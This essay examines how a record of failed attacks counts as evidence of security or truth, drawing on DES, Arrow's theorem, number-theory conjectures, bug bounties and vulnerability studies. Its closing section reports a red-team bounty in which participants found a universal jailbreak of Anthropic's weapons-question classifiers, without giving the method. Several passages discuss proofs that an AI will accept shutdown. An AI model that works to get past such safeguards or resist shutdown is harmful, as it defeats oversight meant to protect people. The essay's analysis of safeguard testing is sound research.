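The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM designed and the US government adopted in 1977, was the main civilian cipher for over twenty years. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis around 1990 and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well, but that small changes to its internal tables made it much weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained that the IBM team had known about the method since 1974 and had chosen the tables to withstand it. They had kept quiet after discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), which feared that publication would reveal a technique useful against many other ciphers.

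Keeping differential cryptanalysis secret did not harm DES, but it left other designers to work without the method. The Japanese company NTT published a faster cipher called FEAL in 1987, and Biham and Shamir later showed that differential cryptanalysis breaks versions with up to 31 rounds faster than trying every key. An agency that had known the method since the 1970s could presumably have attacked FEAL as soon as it appeared. Anyone who looked only at published attacks would have overestimated the cipher's security.

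This is hard to correct for because the evidence arrives so late. *NSA's influence on cryptographic standards* (Bernstein, 2022) describes how one of the NSA's secret history books became public. A research archive at George Washington University began filing requests and appeals in 2006, the website Cryptome filed its own in 2009, and the NSA eventually released the book with parts still missing. According to the book, the NSA had tried to get IBM to shorten the DES key to 48 bits before the two settled on 56.

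DES finally failed because its key was too short. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman warned in 1977 that a rich attacker could build a machine to try every key, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built one that found a key in 56 hours.

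## What happened to theorems, conjectures and voting rules

Cryptographers keep attacking AES because nobody knows how to prove it secure. In mathematics and voting theory, people sometimes do find a proof. Failed attacks still matter after that, because a proof can contain a mistake, and even a correct one, like the proof for seL4, may rest on assumptions that fail in practice. Many mathematical claims also go unproved for a century, and until someone proves them, mathematicians can only test them by looking for exceptions.

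### The search for a satisfactory voting rule

Suppose three voters rank disarmament, cold war and hot war. The first ranks them in that order. The second ranks cold war first, then hot war, then disarmament, and the third ranks hot war first, then disarmament, then cold war. Two of the three prefer disarmament to cold war, two prefer cold war to hot war, and two prefer hot war to disarmament, so majority voting produces a cycle instead of a ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow used these options in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) to illustrate a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet had described in 1785.

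Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, favoured giving points for each place on a ballot. This method always produces a ranking, but it has another fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) illustrates it with four candidates and three voters. One voter ranks them ABCD and the other two rank them BACD. With four points for first place and one for last, B beats A by 11 to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, A wins by 10 to 9, although nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B.

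Later writers, including Charles Dodgson (better known as Lewis Carroll), studied other rules, and each rule had some defect. Their failure to find a fully satisfactory rule was evidence that none existed. Suppose someone in 1947 thought there was a 50% chance that no such rule existed, and a 60% chance that people would have found one by then if it did. The failure would have a Bayes factor of 2.5 and raise the probability of impossibility to 71%.

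But 60% is probably too high, because hardly anyone was looking. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black published a simple condition under which majority voting never produces a cycle. Arrow had found the same condition independently. In *An Interview with Kenneth J. Arrow* (Kelly 1987), he said that finding it takes an hour or two once someone asks the question, and that it "could easily have occurred to Condorcet". If searchers could miss that condition for 160 years, they could also have missed a good voting rule. With a detection probability of 20%, their failure raises the probability of impossibility only to 56%.

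Arrow spent the summer of 1948 at the Rand Corporation, where a philosopher asked him how game theory could treat a whole country as if it had one set of preferences. Arrow tried to write down a rule for combining individual preferences. He later told Kelly that he already knew majority voting would fail, so he tried other rules, and at some point he tried to go through all possible rules systematically. Within weeks he had proved that none would work.

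### Arrow's theorem

Arrow considered rules that take everyone's ranking of the options and produce a ranking for the group. In the form that is now standard, he asked for five things:

1. The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
2. The result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
4. No single voter is a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's.
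5. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two against each other.

Majority voting fails the second condition and Borda's rule fails the fifth. Arrow's theorem is that every rule fails at least one of the conditions when there are three or more options.

A proof by the economist John Geanakoplos shows why. It starts with a rule that meets every condition except perhaps the ban on dictators, and with voters who all rank option B last, so the group must rank B last too. The voters then move B from last to first, one ballot at a time, until every ballot has B first and the group must rank it first. Geanakoplos shows that B never lands in the middle of the group's ranking along the way, so one voter's change must move it from last to first. He then shows that this voter is a dictator.

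With a correct proof, as with the one-time pad, further failed searches would add nothing.

### Blau's correction

Arrow's first proof, in his 1951 book *Social Choice and Individual Values*, was not quite correct. The theorem's first condition required only that voters be free to rank at least one set of three options in any way, while their rankings of the others could be restricted. In 1957 the mathematician Julian Blau showed that the theorem was false as stated.

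For example, a group of friends is choosing among three restaurants and staying at home. Each friend can rank the restaurants in any order but puts staying at home either first or last. The group adopts Anna's ranking of the restaurants, and Ben decides whether staying at home goes above or below them all. This rule always produces a ranking and meets Arrow's other original conditions. Neither Anna nor Ben is a dictator, because Ben can overrule Anna about staying at home and she can overrule him about the restaurants.

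Arrow had meant to rule out unfair arrangements like this one, but his conditions didn't. In the second edition (1963), he required the rule to work for every possible combination of rankings of all the options, which made the theorem correct. Murakami had already argued in *A Note on the General Possibility Theorem of the Social Welfare Function* (1961) that Blau's criticism was justified but left the essence of Arrow's argument intact.

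The false version survived for six years, during which the book made Arrow's reputation. Ken-ichi Inada published a different proof in 1954, which might have looked like independent confirmation. But Cato (2013) points out in *Alternative proofs of Arrow's general possibility theorem* that Blau's objection applied to that proof too, because Inada had started from Arrow's conditions, which contained the mistake. Another result in Arrow's book failed for the same reason. Arrow told Kelly he suspected that it, or something like it, was true, but he had never gone back to repair it.

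### What computers found in the proofs

In *Social Choice Theory in HOL* (2009), Tobias Nipkow translated two of Geanakoplos's proofs into a form that the program Isabelle could check. Isabelle accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The proof described above contained no errors, but one step that Geanakoplos had treated as obvious needed about twenty lines of argument. In *Formalizing Arrow's theorem* (2009), Freek Wiedijk checked the same proof with a different program, Mizar, and had to fill the same gap.

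The other proof had bigger gaps. It relied on a comparison between two pairs of options, and a 2001 version left out cases where the pairs overlap. Nipkow emailed Geanakoplos about this in 2002. The 2005 journal version covered one of the missing cases but still left out another. A 2007 textbook chapter by Noam Nisan, based on that proof, also left out cases. When Nipkow asked about one, Nisan replied that it could not occur, but he was relying on a different assumption from the one the proof needed.

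None of this made the theorem false, and Nipkow filled every gap. But the gaps show how little many readers check. In 1979 the philosopher Richard Routley wrote that both the original and the textbook proofs of Arrow's theorem were invalid. Thirty years later Nipkow found three citations of Routley's paper on Google Scholar and more than 5,000 of Arrow's book. Counting those thousands of citations as failed attacks would have greatly overstated the evidence that the published proofs were complete.

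A proof checker would have rejected Arrow's 1951 proof because the conclusion doesn't follow from the conditions. It would not detect an unrealistic condition, or a formal statement that doesn't mean what its author intended. A machine-checked proof therefore practically ends attacks on the inference, but people can still attack the premises and the wording.

The largest example is the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the AI model Claude had proved it. The proof is 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that by the next day independent mathematicians had confirmed all the steps with several checking programs. A bug in one program would therefore not be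 enough to let a false step through.

Nobody has read the whole argument in ordinary language. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to produce such a version passed 250,000 pages. Human readers are still needed for the much shorter task of checking that the statement in Lean really is the Riemann hypothesis, as Yates (2026) pointed out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* on the day of the announcement. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that two organisations that maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics endorsed the proof of the original hypothesis the day after the announcement.

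### A security proof with a mistake in it

Most security proofs have had only human readers. The cipher AES encrypts sixteen bytes at a time, so encrypting longer messages requires a procedure called a mode. In 2004 the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway published a fast mode called OCB2, with a proof that nobody could read or forge messages unless the underlying cipher was weak. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) included OCB2 in a standard in 2009.

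In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed that an attacker who can get one suitable message encrypted with OCB2 can use the result to forge another that the recipient will accept as genuine. Within weeks, Bertram Poettering and Tetsu Iwata extended the attack to reading secret messages. The flaw was in OCB2, not AES. Rogaway's proof used a component that is secure only if the designer follows certain rules, and OCB2 broke one of them in how it handled the last block of a message. ISO then began removing OCB2 from the standard.

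The attack needs almost no computation, so someone could have carried it out in 2004. Nobody knows how many people had checked the proof, but the attack's simplicity suggests that few had carefully compared that step with the design. The proof may also have discouraged attackers, since a design with a security proof looks like a poor target to anyone hoping to publish a break. In that case, fourteen years without a break were weaker evidence of OCB2's security than they would have been for a similar design without a proof.

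### Attacks on the premises

Economists who dislike Arrow's conclusion have mostly attacked his conditions. Black's result is an early example. Suppose three people who share an office must choose between 17, 20 and 23 degrees. One wants the room as cold as possible and another as warm as possible. The third prefers 20, then 23, then 17. Each person has a favourite temperature and, on either side of it, likes temperatures less the further away they are. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Black proved that if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences along the same line, majority voting always gives a ranking, with the middle voter's favourite at the top. In the office, that ranking is 20, then 23, then 17.

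This drops Arrow's requirement that a voting rule work for any combination of rankings, so it doesn't contradict his theorem. It is more useful to an office choosing a temperature than to a country choosing between candidates who differ on many issues.

Another way out is to collect more information from each voter. If voters grade the candidates, say from "excellent" to "terrible", the candidates can be ranked by their median grades. With an odd number of voters, this meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are rewritten for grades, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Changing one candidate's grades doesn't affect how two others compare. But one voter's "good" may be another's "acceptable", and if voters can differ widely in this way, a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies.

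Arrow had allowed only rankings, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that measuring how strongly each person prefers one option to another isn't enough to avoid the impossibility. The strength of preferences must also be comparable between people.

So the early searchers' failure was better evidence that no rule based on rankings is fully satisfactory than that no voting rule is. Late in life, Arrow accepted that his theorem had left out the possibility of grading. The fifth condition, which Borda's rule violates, had seemed so natural to him that he hardly examined it. He told Kelly that if he had realised how crucial it was, he "might have been more disturbed".

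An alignment proposal can also come with a proof, for example that an AI system will accept shutdown if it has a particular fixed goal, reasons without error and cannot change its own program. If a proof checker verifies the argument, critics can stop looking for a wrong step. The chance that the real system will accept shutdown then depends heavily on how likely it is to meet the proof's assumptions. If a proof has five independent assumptions, each with a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 59%.

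If one of a safety proof's assumptions is false, the system may still accept shutdown, but the proof no longer gives any reason to expect it. A false premise in Arrow's theorem, by contrast, is good news for voters, since a better voting rule may be available. A survival record for a proposal that relies on a proof should therefore list the attempts to show that real systems violate its assumptions, because ten years without anyone finding a mistake in the algebra is evidence only that the algebra is correct.

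### Conjectures with long records

A conjecture about whole numbers is easy to attack, since a computer can check one case after another. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, up to any number above 1, at least half of the whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats (8 = 2 × 2 × 2 has three). Brian Haselgrove disproved this in 1958. The smallest exception is 906,150,257, so anyone who had checked the first 900 million cases would have found nothing wrong.

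In 1897 Franz Mertens made a conjecture about a running total over the whole numbers. The total skips any number divisible by the square of a prime. It goes up by 1 for each remaining number with an even number of prime factors and down by 1 for each with an odd number. Mertens conjectured that, for every n above 1, the total at n stays between −√n and √n. In 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved that it eventually goes outside those limits, although they couldn't say where. Nobody has found an exception yet, and people have checked every number up to 10^16.

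| Conjecture | Proposed | Evidence in its favour | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens | 1897 | No exception up to 10^16 | Refuted in 1985 |
| Pólya | 1919 | No exception below 906,150,257 | Refuted in 1958 |
| Jacobian | 1939 | Proofs of several special cases | Refuted with AI in July 2026 |
| Riemann | 1859 | More than 12 trillion cases | Proved with AI in November 2026 |

The Riemann hypothesis is that certain solutions of an equation all lie on one line. According to *Levent Alpöge’s AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026), people had found more than 12 trillion of them on it. Mertens's conjecture has passed about 800 times as many checks, and it is false. The checks for the two conjectures aren't really comparable, but the number passed clearly isn't a good measure of evidence.

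Checking more cases helps only if a false conjecture would probably have failed in the range checked. Suppose the first exception to a false conjecture is equally likely to have any number of digits from 1 to 100. Checking every number of up to nine digits would find it 9% of the time, so finding no exception gives a Bayes factor of 1.10 in favor of the conjecture. Going up to sixteen digits means checking ten million times as many numbers but raises the factor only to 1.19.

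Mertens's conjecture even seemed to have a comfortable margin, because apart from very small numbers, the total has stayed below 60% of the limit everywhere anyone has checked. But number theorists expect its peaks, relative to √n, to grow roughly as fast as the logarithm of the logarithm of the logarithm of n. This triple logarithm is about 1.3 when n is 10^16 and about 1.7 when n is 10^100, so computer checks would show hardly any growth.

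Theory gave a better warning than checking cases did. In 1942 Albert Ingham showed that Pólya's and Mertens's conjectures would both require an unlikely pattern in the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Nobody had evidence for that pattern, and many number theorists came to doubt both conjectures while every case checked still fit them.

The Jacobian conjecture was about maps defined by polynomials, such as one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). The conjecture was that if such a map satisfies a simple condition on its derivatives, another polynomial map reverses it. Mathematicians had proved this for all maps of degree two, and for maps in two variables up to degree 100. They had also produced many faulty proofs of the whole conjecture. Repeated failure to prove a claim is some evidence against it, just as failure to refute it is some evidence for it. But the Riemann hypothesis had resisted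 proof for even longer, and most mathematicians believe it is true.

Textbooks include Pólya's and Mertens's conjectures because the outcome was surprising, so the table doesn't show that three in four well-supported conjectures are false. A conjecture that fails at the number 12 is soon forgotten, and one that a student proves in a week becomes a theorem and is rarely remembered as a conjecture. To estimate a base rate, someone would have to list all the conjectures from certain journals in certain years, before knowing the outcomes, and then follow them up. Bernstein could do something like this for ciphers because NIST had published the full list of entrants.

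### What a revised proposal keeps

In *Proofs and Refutations*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos studied how mathematicians respond to counterexamples. The book is a conversation in an imaginary classroom about Leonhard Euler's formula that, for solids with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hole inside it has twice as many of each, so the total is 4.

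Some of the students say a hollow cube isn't a proper solid and change the definition to exclude it. Others limit the claim to solids without holes or dents. Lakatos preferred to find the step in the proof that the counterexample violates and make that step a condition of the theorem. In the usual proof, one removes a face and stretches the rest flat. This is impossible with the hollow cube, so the improved theorem covers only solids that can be flattened this way.

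All three replies narrow the claim without changing any solids. If the formula had been tested on 100 solids and the new claim still covers 90 of them, those 90 tests still count in full. The hollow cube adds no support, because the author chose the new claim to exclude it. An alignment researcher who changes "this system will accept shutdown" to "this system will accept shutdown if it doesn't expect to be restarted" can likewise keep the earlier failed attacks that meet the new condition. But anyone who needed the original claim now has a weaker one, even if it has survived many tests.

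If the author changes the design, however, the attacks it survived earlier may no longer count in its favor. DES's resistance to differential cryptanalysis depended on its internal tables, so a cryptographer who had altered them could not have relied on its old record. Each earlier attack must be rechecked to see whether it failed because of something that has since changed.

Repairing one flaw also doesn't show whether others remain. Suppose that of 100 proposals, 40 have no flaw, 30 have one and 30 have two, and attackers find each flaw half the time.

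- They find nothing in 62 or 63 proposals, of which 40 are sound. An unbroken proposal therefore has a 64% chance of being sound.
- They find exactly one flaw in 30 proposals. For 15 of these it was the only flaw, so after a perfect repair the chance of soundness is 50%.

The repaired proposals are less likely to be sound than the unbroken ones, but still more likely than the 40% they all started with. However, if one repair in five introduces a new flaw, a repaired proposal's chance of being sound falls back to 40%, even though it survived the other attacks.

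Arrow avoided this problem by proving the corrected theorem, which computers later confirmed. Someone who writes an alignment proposal usually has to give the revised version back to the critics, some of whom may have lost interest after breaking the first one.

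## How the number and incentives of attackers change the evidence

Critics who have already broken one version of a proposal have less to gain from breaking the next, but doing so takes just as much time. Attackers decide whether to look for a flaw, and whether to tell anyone about it, partly based on what they expect to gain. The best data on this come from bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws in their software.

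### Who searches and who reports

Suppose a company offers $10,000 for a flaw in its software. An expert would have to search for a month, which would cost her $8,000 in other earnings, and she thinks she has a 20% chance of finding one. On average the search would bring in $2,000, so she does something else. Someone who is in it for the money attacks only when

chance of success × reward > cost of the attack

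For this expert, the reward would have to be above $40,000.

An attacker's chance of success depends on whether the software has a flaw as well as on her skill, so software with a good reputation deters attackers. If a convincing security proof led her to estimate her chance at 2%, she would want a reward of more than $400,000 to try. This deterrence may be part of why OCB2 went unbroken for fourteen years.

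Once she has found a flaw, she has already paid for the search, so she only has to decide whether to report the flaw, sell it to a broker, use it herself or do nothing with it. Her choice depends on reputation, legal risk and conscience, but also on price. If a broker pays $50,000, the search is worth making, because a 20% chance of $50,000 is worth $10,000 and the search costs $8,000. A low bounty may therefore leave the searching to people who don't intend to report what they find.

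An unclaimed prize can mean that the system is sound, that the prize was too small, or that someone sold the flaw elsewhere. Suppose again that 20 of 100 systems are sound, and that people who search a flawed system find the flaw three-quarters of the time. A small prize attracts searchers to only half of the systems, and a third of those who find a flaw sell it elsewhere. A large prize attracts searchers to all of the systems, and few of those who find a flaw sell it elsewhere.

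| | Small prize | Large prize |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 20 | 20 |
| Flawed, but nobody searched | 40 | 0 |
| Flawed, but the searchers missed it | 10 | 20 |
| Flawed, and the finder sold the flaw | 10 | 4 |
| Total with the prize unclaimed | 80 | 44 |
| Chance that such a system is sound | 25% | 45% |

The small prize barely raises the figure from its starting point of 20%, and even the large one leaves it below the 50% we would get if everyone who found a flaw reported it. No prize helps much if the people who could win it are working on something else, as happened with SIKE's $50,000 challenge.

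The number of people who sign up for a bounty can also be misleading, because companies usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. If ten equally good hunters are looking for the same flaw, each has about a one in ten chance of being paid, so each may work less than a single hunter would.

Critics of an alignment proposal have weaker incentives than any of these people. Apart from occasional prizes for alignment ideas, their reward is mostly the respect of other readers, which they get only if those readers accept the objection. Suppose a careful reading takes a week and has a 10% chance of finding a real flaw, and readers would accept half of such objections. A critic would then average one accepted objection per twenty weeks of work, so most capable people probably won't put in the time.

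### Reading security from a price

If attackers respond to money, the price at which someone will sell a flaw might measure how secure a system is. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed this as a way for buyers to compare products. Schechter's measure, the "cost to break" or break price, is the lowest expected cost at which anyone could find and exploit a flaw in the system.

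A company can put an upper limit on a competitor's break price by buying a working attack on the competitor's product. If it paid $5,000, a criminal could presumably have bought the same attack for that price. The company can put a lower limit on its own break price by offering a fixed reward for every new flaw and repairing each one until the reports stop. Schechter thought that if the reports stopped at a reward of $20,000, the company could claim that its product costs at least $20,000 to break.

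A fixed reward is wasteful while many flaws are still cheap to find, so he suggested starting low and raising the reward over time. Suppose it rises by $1,000 a week, and three testers could each find a flaw, at costs of $4,000, $9,000 and $30,000. The first tester would like to wait for a bigger payment, but has to report before the reward passes $9,000, because the second tester will then step in. The company pays between $4,000 and $9,000 and learns roughly what the flaw cost to find.

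A break price supports the claim that attackers of a stated strength can't find a flaw, but not the claim that none exists. It also depends partly on whether testers expect to find one. If they all think a system is sound, nobody will search it for $20,000, even if the flaw would take an afternoon to find. Schechter's lower limit depends on testers knowing their chances of success reasonably well, but they may have no idea what those chances are for a new kind of system.

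How much an attacker can gain matters too. Schechter suggests that a system costing $1,000 to break can protect $100 from a thief, but only if the thief can't use the attack ten times. Someone who finds a flaw in widely used software, or in the safeguards of an AI model, can often use it thousands of times.

In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in its main bug bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010, which gave a good test of how much the size of rewards matters. Rewards there had hardly changed since 2013. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it, using 957 flaws reported by outsiders. Reports about the most sensitive systems rose from 0.33 a month to 3.33, or from about six reports before the change to 20 after it. There was no significant change in two other Google programmes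 that kept their old rewards.

Most of the flaws behind that summer's tenfold rise in reports were probably already in Google's software, or would have appeared anyway, but nobody had found it worthwhile to look for them. If reports arrive at random at these rates, a month with no report of this kind had a 72% chance of happening at the old prices and less than a 4% chance at the new ones. Such a month would therefore be evidence that the most sensitive systems had no such flaws, with a Bayes factor of 1.4 before the change and about 28 after it.

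Higher payments had a much smaller effect on the total number of flaws reported. Wang and colleagues estimate that doubling the average payment increases it by only about 20%. The number of newcomers didn't rise significantly, but a small group of very productive ones joined, and existing participants moved to the more valuable targets. The result is somewhat uncertain because Google launched a separate programme for its cloud products that October, and the numbers for the top category are small. But higher prizes seem mainly to change who looks for flaws and where, which a count of participants wouldn't show.

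### What a crowd of hunters finds

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) covers three years of payments by Google and Mozilla for flaws found in their browsers. Google spent about $580,000 on 501 bounties for Chrome, or roughly $1,160 each, and Mozilla spent about $570,000 on 190 for Firefox, or roughly $3,000 each. Google usually paid little but offered a few large rewards, while Mozilla paid a fixed amount. Both programmes seemed to be good value compared with hiring full-time researchers.

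The bounties accounted for 28% of the flaws that Google patched and announced in Chrome, and 24% of those in Firefox. The companies learned of the rest in other ways, so a browser maker relying on its bounty alone could have missed most of the flaws. If we treat 28% as the chance that bounty hunters find a given flaw within three years, then three years without a report is evidence against that flaw's existence with a Bayes factor of only about 1.4. This rough estimate is too low if hunters would soon have found some of the flaws that others found first, and too high if some flaws remained undiscovered.

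Most people who won a reward in either programme won exactly one. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) found a similar pattern in 35 public bounties on HackerOne, a platform that runs them for many companies. On curves fitted to the rewards that researchers had collected up to February 2016, a researcher's tenth find in one programme is about 1.4% as frequent as a first find. The total reward by the tenth find is about 25 times as large as by the first, but that doesn't make up for the lower chance, so it pays to move on to another company's software.

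A programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many finds. In the simple model of independent attackers, finds level off as the flaws run out, and there was no sign of that here. The programmes probably still had plenty of flaws left. It's also possible that companies with worse software attracted more researchers, which would produce the same pattern even if no newcomer was especially useful.

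Maillart and colleagues think their results support Brady and colleagues' explanation of why new testers find bugs that earlier ones missed. They advise companies to recruit people who haven't seen the software before, even if that means keeping fewer of the testers who have done well.

The typical programme also produced fewer finds as it aged. On the fitted curve, the number per week falls by about two thirds between the first week and the sixteenth. Some of this decline happened because hunters moved to newer programmes, where flaws were easier to find. Each time another company launched a programme, existing ones received about one report fewer that month. A company could therefore easily mistake a fall in reports for a sign that its software is nearly free of flaws.

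### How long flaws stay hidden

OpenBSD is a free operating system whose developers have always put security first. They audited the code extensively in its early years and fixed many flaws. *Milk or Wine*, by Ozment and Schechter, used the project's public archive to find when each security flaw reported between May 1998 and November 2005 had entered the code.

Of 140 flaws, 87 had been present since the start of the study, after the audit. People took 2.6 years to report half of those 87, and the true median for all the original flaws is longer, since some were still unreported at the end. Reports of original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. By one statistical estimate, about 68% of the original flaws had been reported, which would leave roughly 40 unreported after seven and a half years of public scrutiny.

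Ozment and Schechter could not measure how many people were looking, how skilled they were or how long they spent. If half of these people lost interest after four years, the number of reports might have halved without the remaining flaws becoming any harder to find. Clark, Frei and colleagues strengthened this concern in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010). They studied a decade of flaws in many programs and concluded that circumstances outside the software affect the rate of discovery much more than the software's quality does.

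Researchers also disagreed about whether the rate falls at all. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, had looked at four other operating systems. He saw no convincing decline in three of them and couldn't rule out that people go on finding flaws at a constant rate for years. Later evidence favours the view that the rate falls, at least for well-maintained software. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox, and found that both became more secure with age. They also found that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors did, so a program that keeps growing keeps acquiring flaws.

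All these studies count flaws that somebody made public. The research institute RAND got a rare look at undisclosed flaws when a private group that finds them and keeps them secret shared its records. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* covers 207 attack programs from 2002 to 2016, each exploiting a flaw that the software's maker didn't know about. On average, these flaws stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years after the group found them. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed unknown for more than nine and a half years.

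Suppose a program has a single flaw like this, and someone already has a working attack. If such flaws last 6.9 years on average and the risk of discovery is constant, there is a 48% chance that the public will hear nothing about it for five years. Five years without a public report therefore give a Bayes factor of about 2 in favour of soundness, which raises a 20% probability that the program is sound to about 34%.

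In a typical year, other people found and published only 5.7% of the flaws the group was holding, though the figure was 40% when Ablon treated the fourteen years as a single period. The yearly figure was low either because the software had so many flaws that two searchers rarely found the same one, or because each flaw was very hard to find. Both figures count only published flaws, so another secret group may have held many of the same ones without outsiders knowing. Ablon warns that the results apply only to similar collections, and the group's collection contained only flaws that skilled people were able to find.

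### Many eyes

In the essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that if enough people test a program and read its code, someone will soon notice almost any problem. People often cite this as a reason to trust software whose code is public.

Heartbleed is the best-known case against assuming that flaws in public, widely used code will be found quickly. It was a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that encrypted traffic for a large share of the world's websites. A version released in March 2012 failed to check a length supplied by the other computer, so anyone could make a server send back pieces of its memory, sometimes including passwords and secret keys. Nobody reported the flaw until April 2014, even though the code was public and millions of people depended on it.

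Hardly any of those millions had read the code, though. OpenSSL had a handful of regular developers, only one of them full-time, and received very little in donations. Companies that used it had good reason to want it checked, but just as much reason to hope that someone else would pay. In the incentive model, the reward for any one reader was tiny compared with the effort of going through a large and difficult program.

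Then a Google engineer and a team at the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found Heartbleed within days of each other. Researchers had just found serious mistakes in two other encryption libraries, which may have prompted both to look. That would fit Maillart and colleagues' account as well as Raymond's. The bug was easy to find for people who looked in the right place, but almost nobody had looked there for two years.

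Taken literally, Raymond's claim can't be proven wrong, because whenever a bug lasts for years, a defender can say that there weren't enough eyeballs. Herley's example of a password that someone will guess "eventually" has the same defect. If "enough" means the number of eyeballs that real projects have had, the claim is false, since OpenBSD's flaws took years to come out despite unusually careful developers. The weaker claim that new readers tend to find things earlier readers missed does hold up, but to apply it we have to count the people who looked for flaws, not all the users.

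### AI-found flaws in 2026

AI systems have made searching for flaws much less work. CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, gained 48,196 entries in 2025 by Cisco Talos's count. In July 2026, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* reported that forecasters had raised their forecast for the year to about 66,000, because new entries were already running 46% above their earlier forecast. The forecasters attribute the rise to searches with AI and to changes in how people report flaws.

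Many of these programs had looked fairly secure because finding their flaws took more expert time than anyone would pay for. When searching for flaws becomes cheaper, the same prize attracts more searches, and having survived earlier attacks becomes weaker evidence that a program will survive later ones.

So far, attackers have used few of the new flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 495 flaws with first evidence of real attacks in the first half of the year. That is equal to 1.4% of the number newly catalogued, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Attackers had used 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI.

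Known attacks on flawed programs are rare, which is reassuring for anyone who runs the software but makes a history without incidents nearly worthless as evidence of soundness. If a flawed program has a 1.4% chance of suffering a known attack in some period, then getting through that period without one has a Bayes factor of about 1.01. A company may say that nobody has ever exploited its product, but the same is true of nearly all flawed products.

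Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its effort to search important software with AI, but by mid-2026 VulnCheck could trace only 126 published CVE entries to it. Easier searching doesn't help much with confirming a flaw or repairing it without breaking something else.

AI also makes it easy to write a report about a flaw that doesn't exist. VulnCheck found that much of the AI-written attack code published for flaws from 2025 doesn't work or is fake. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool built into an enormous number of devices, stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026, after worthless reports, many written with AI, had taken up too much of their time.

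Junk reports can make a survival record look better than it should. Suppose a maintainer can check 20 reports a week. If she receives 20, five of them real, she confirms all five. If AI tools increase that to 200, ten of them real, and she can't tell which to read first, she will confirm about one. The record then shows fewer breaks even though more people have found flaws, because a flaw is recorded as a break only if someone confirms it. An alignment researcher who gets fifty long AI-written objections to a proposal is in much the same position, and may answer none of them.

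### One safeguard and two groups of attackers

Anthropic has offered bounties for breaking one of its own AI safeguards. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the safeguard, a set of filters meant to stop the model Claude from answering questions about chemical, biological and similar weapons. The company was most worried about a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets detailed answers to a whole list of forbidden questions. It first invited outsiders to attack a prototype and later opened an improved version to the public for a week.

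| | Invited bounty | Public trial, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | more than 3,000 | about 3,700 |
| Length | two months | seven days |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Top prize for a universal jailbreak | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks found | none | one, and one borderline case |

Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days of the public trial, but four participants or teams did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another came close, while the other two had used different methods for different questions. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

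One week of public access showed that the safeguard, at least in its improved version, had a universal jailbreak, which someone who had seen only the first result might have ruled out. Anthropic had written that the filters might not stop every universal jailbreak but would make one much harder to find, and the public trial is consistent with that.

Chance could explain much of the difference between the two results. By the rule of three, no success among 183 people is compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.6%. In the larger public trial, one person in 339 succeeded, or 0.3%. If everyone in the first group had also had a one in 339 chance of success, all 183 would still have failed 58% of the time. So the first result was not strong evidence against a weakness of this size, and we don't need to assume that the second group was better.

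The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests, which may have made it harder to get past than the version in the public trial. In that trial, an automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have watched for people who repeatedly triggered them and fixed the weakness they were using. The grader and the unchanged filters made the public trial easier than a real attack, so its result may overstate the risk in real use.

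The money can't have been the participants' main motive. One full prize spread over the 3,000 hours of the first stage comes to about $5 an hour, and the $55,000 paid in the second stage comes to about $15 an hour. Participants presumably also wanted the reputation or enjoyed the problem. Someone who wanted to use the forbidden answers would have a different reason to keep going, and no reason to report a success.

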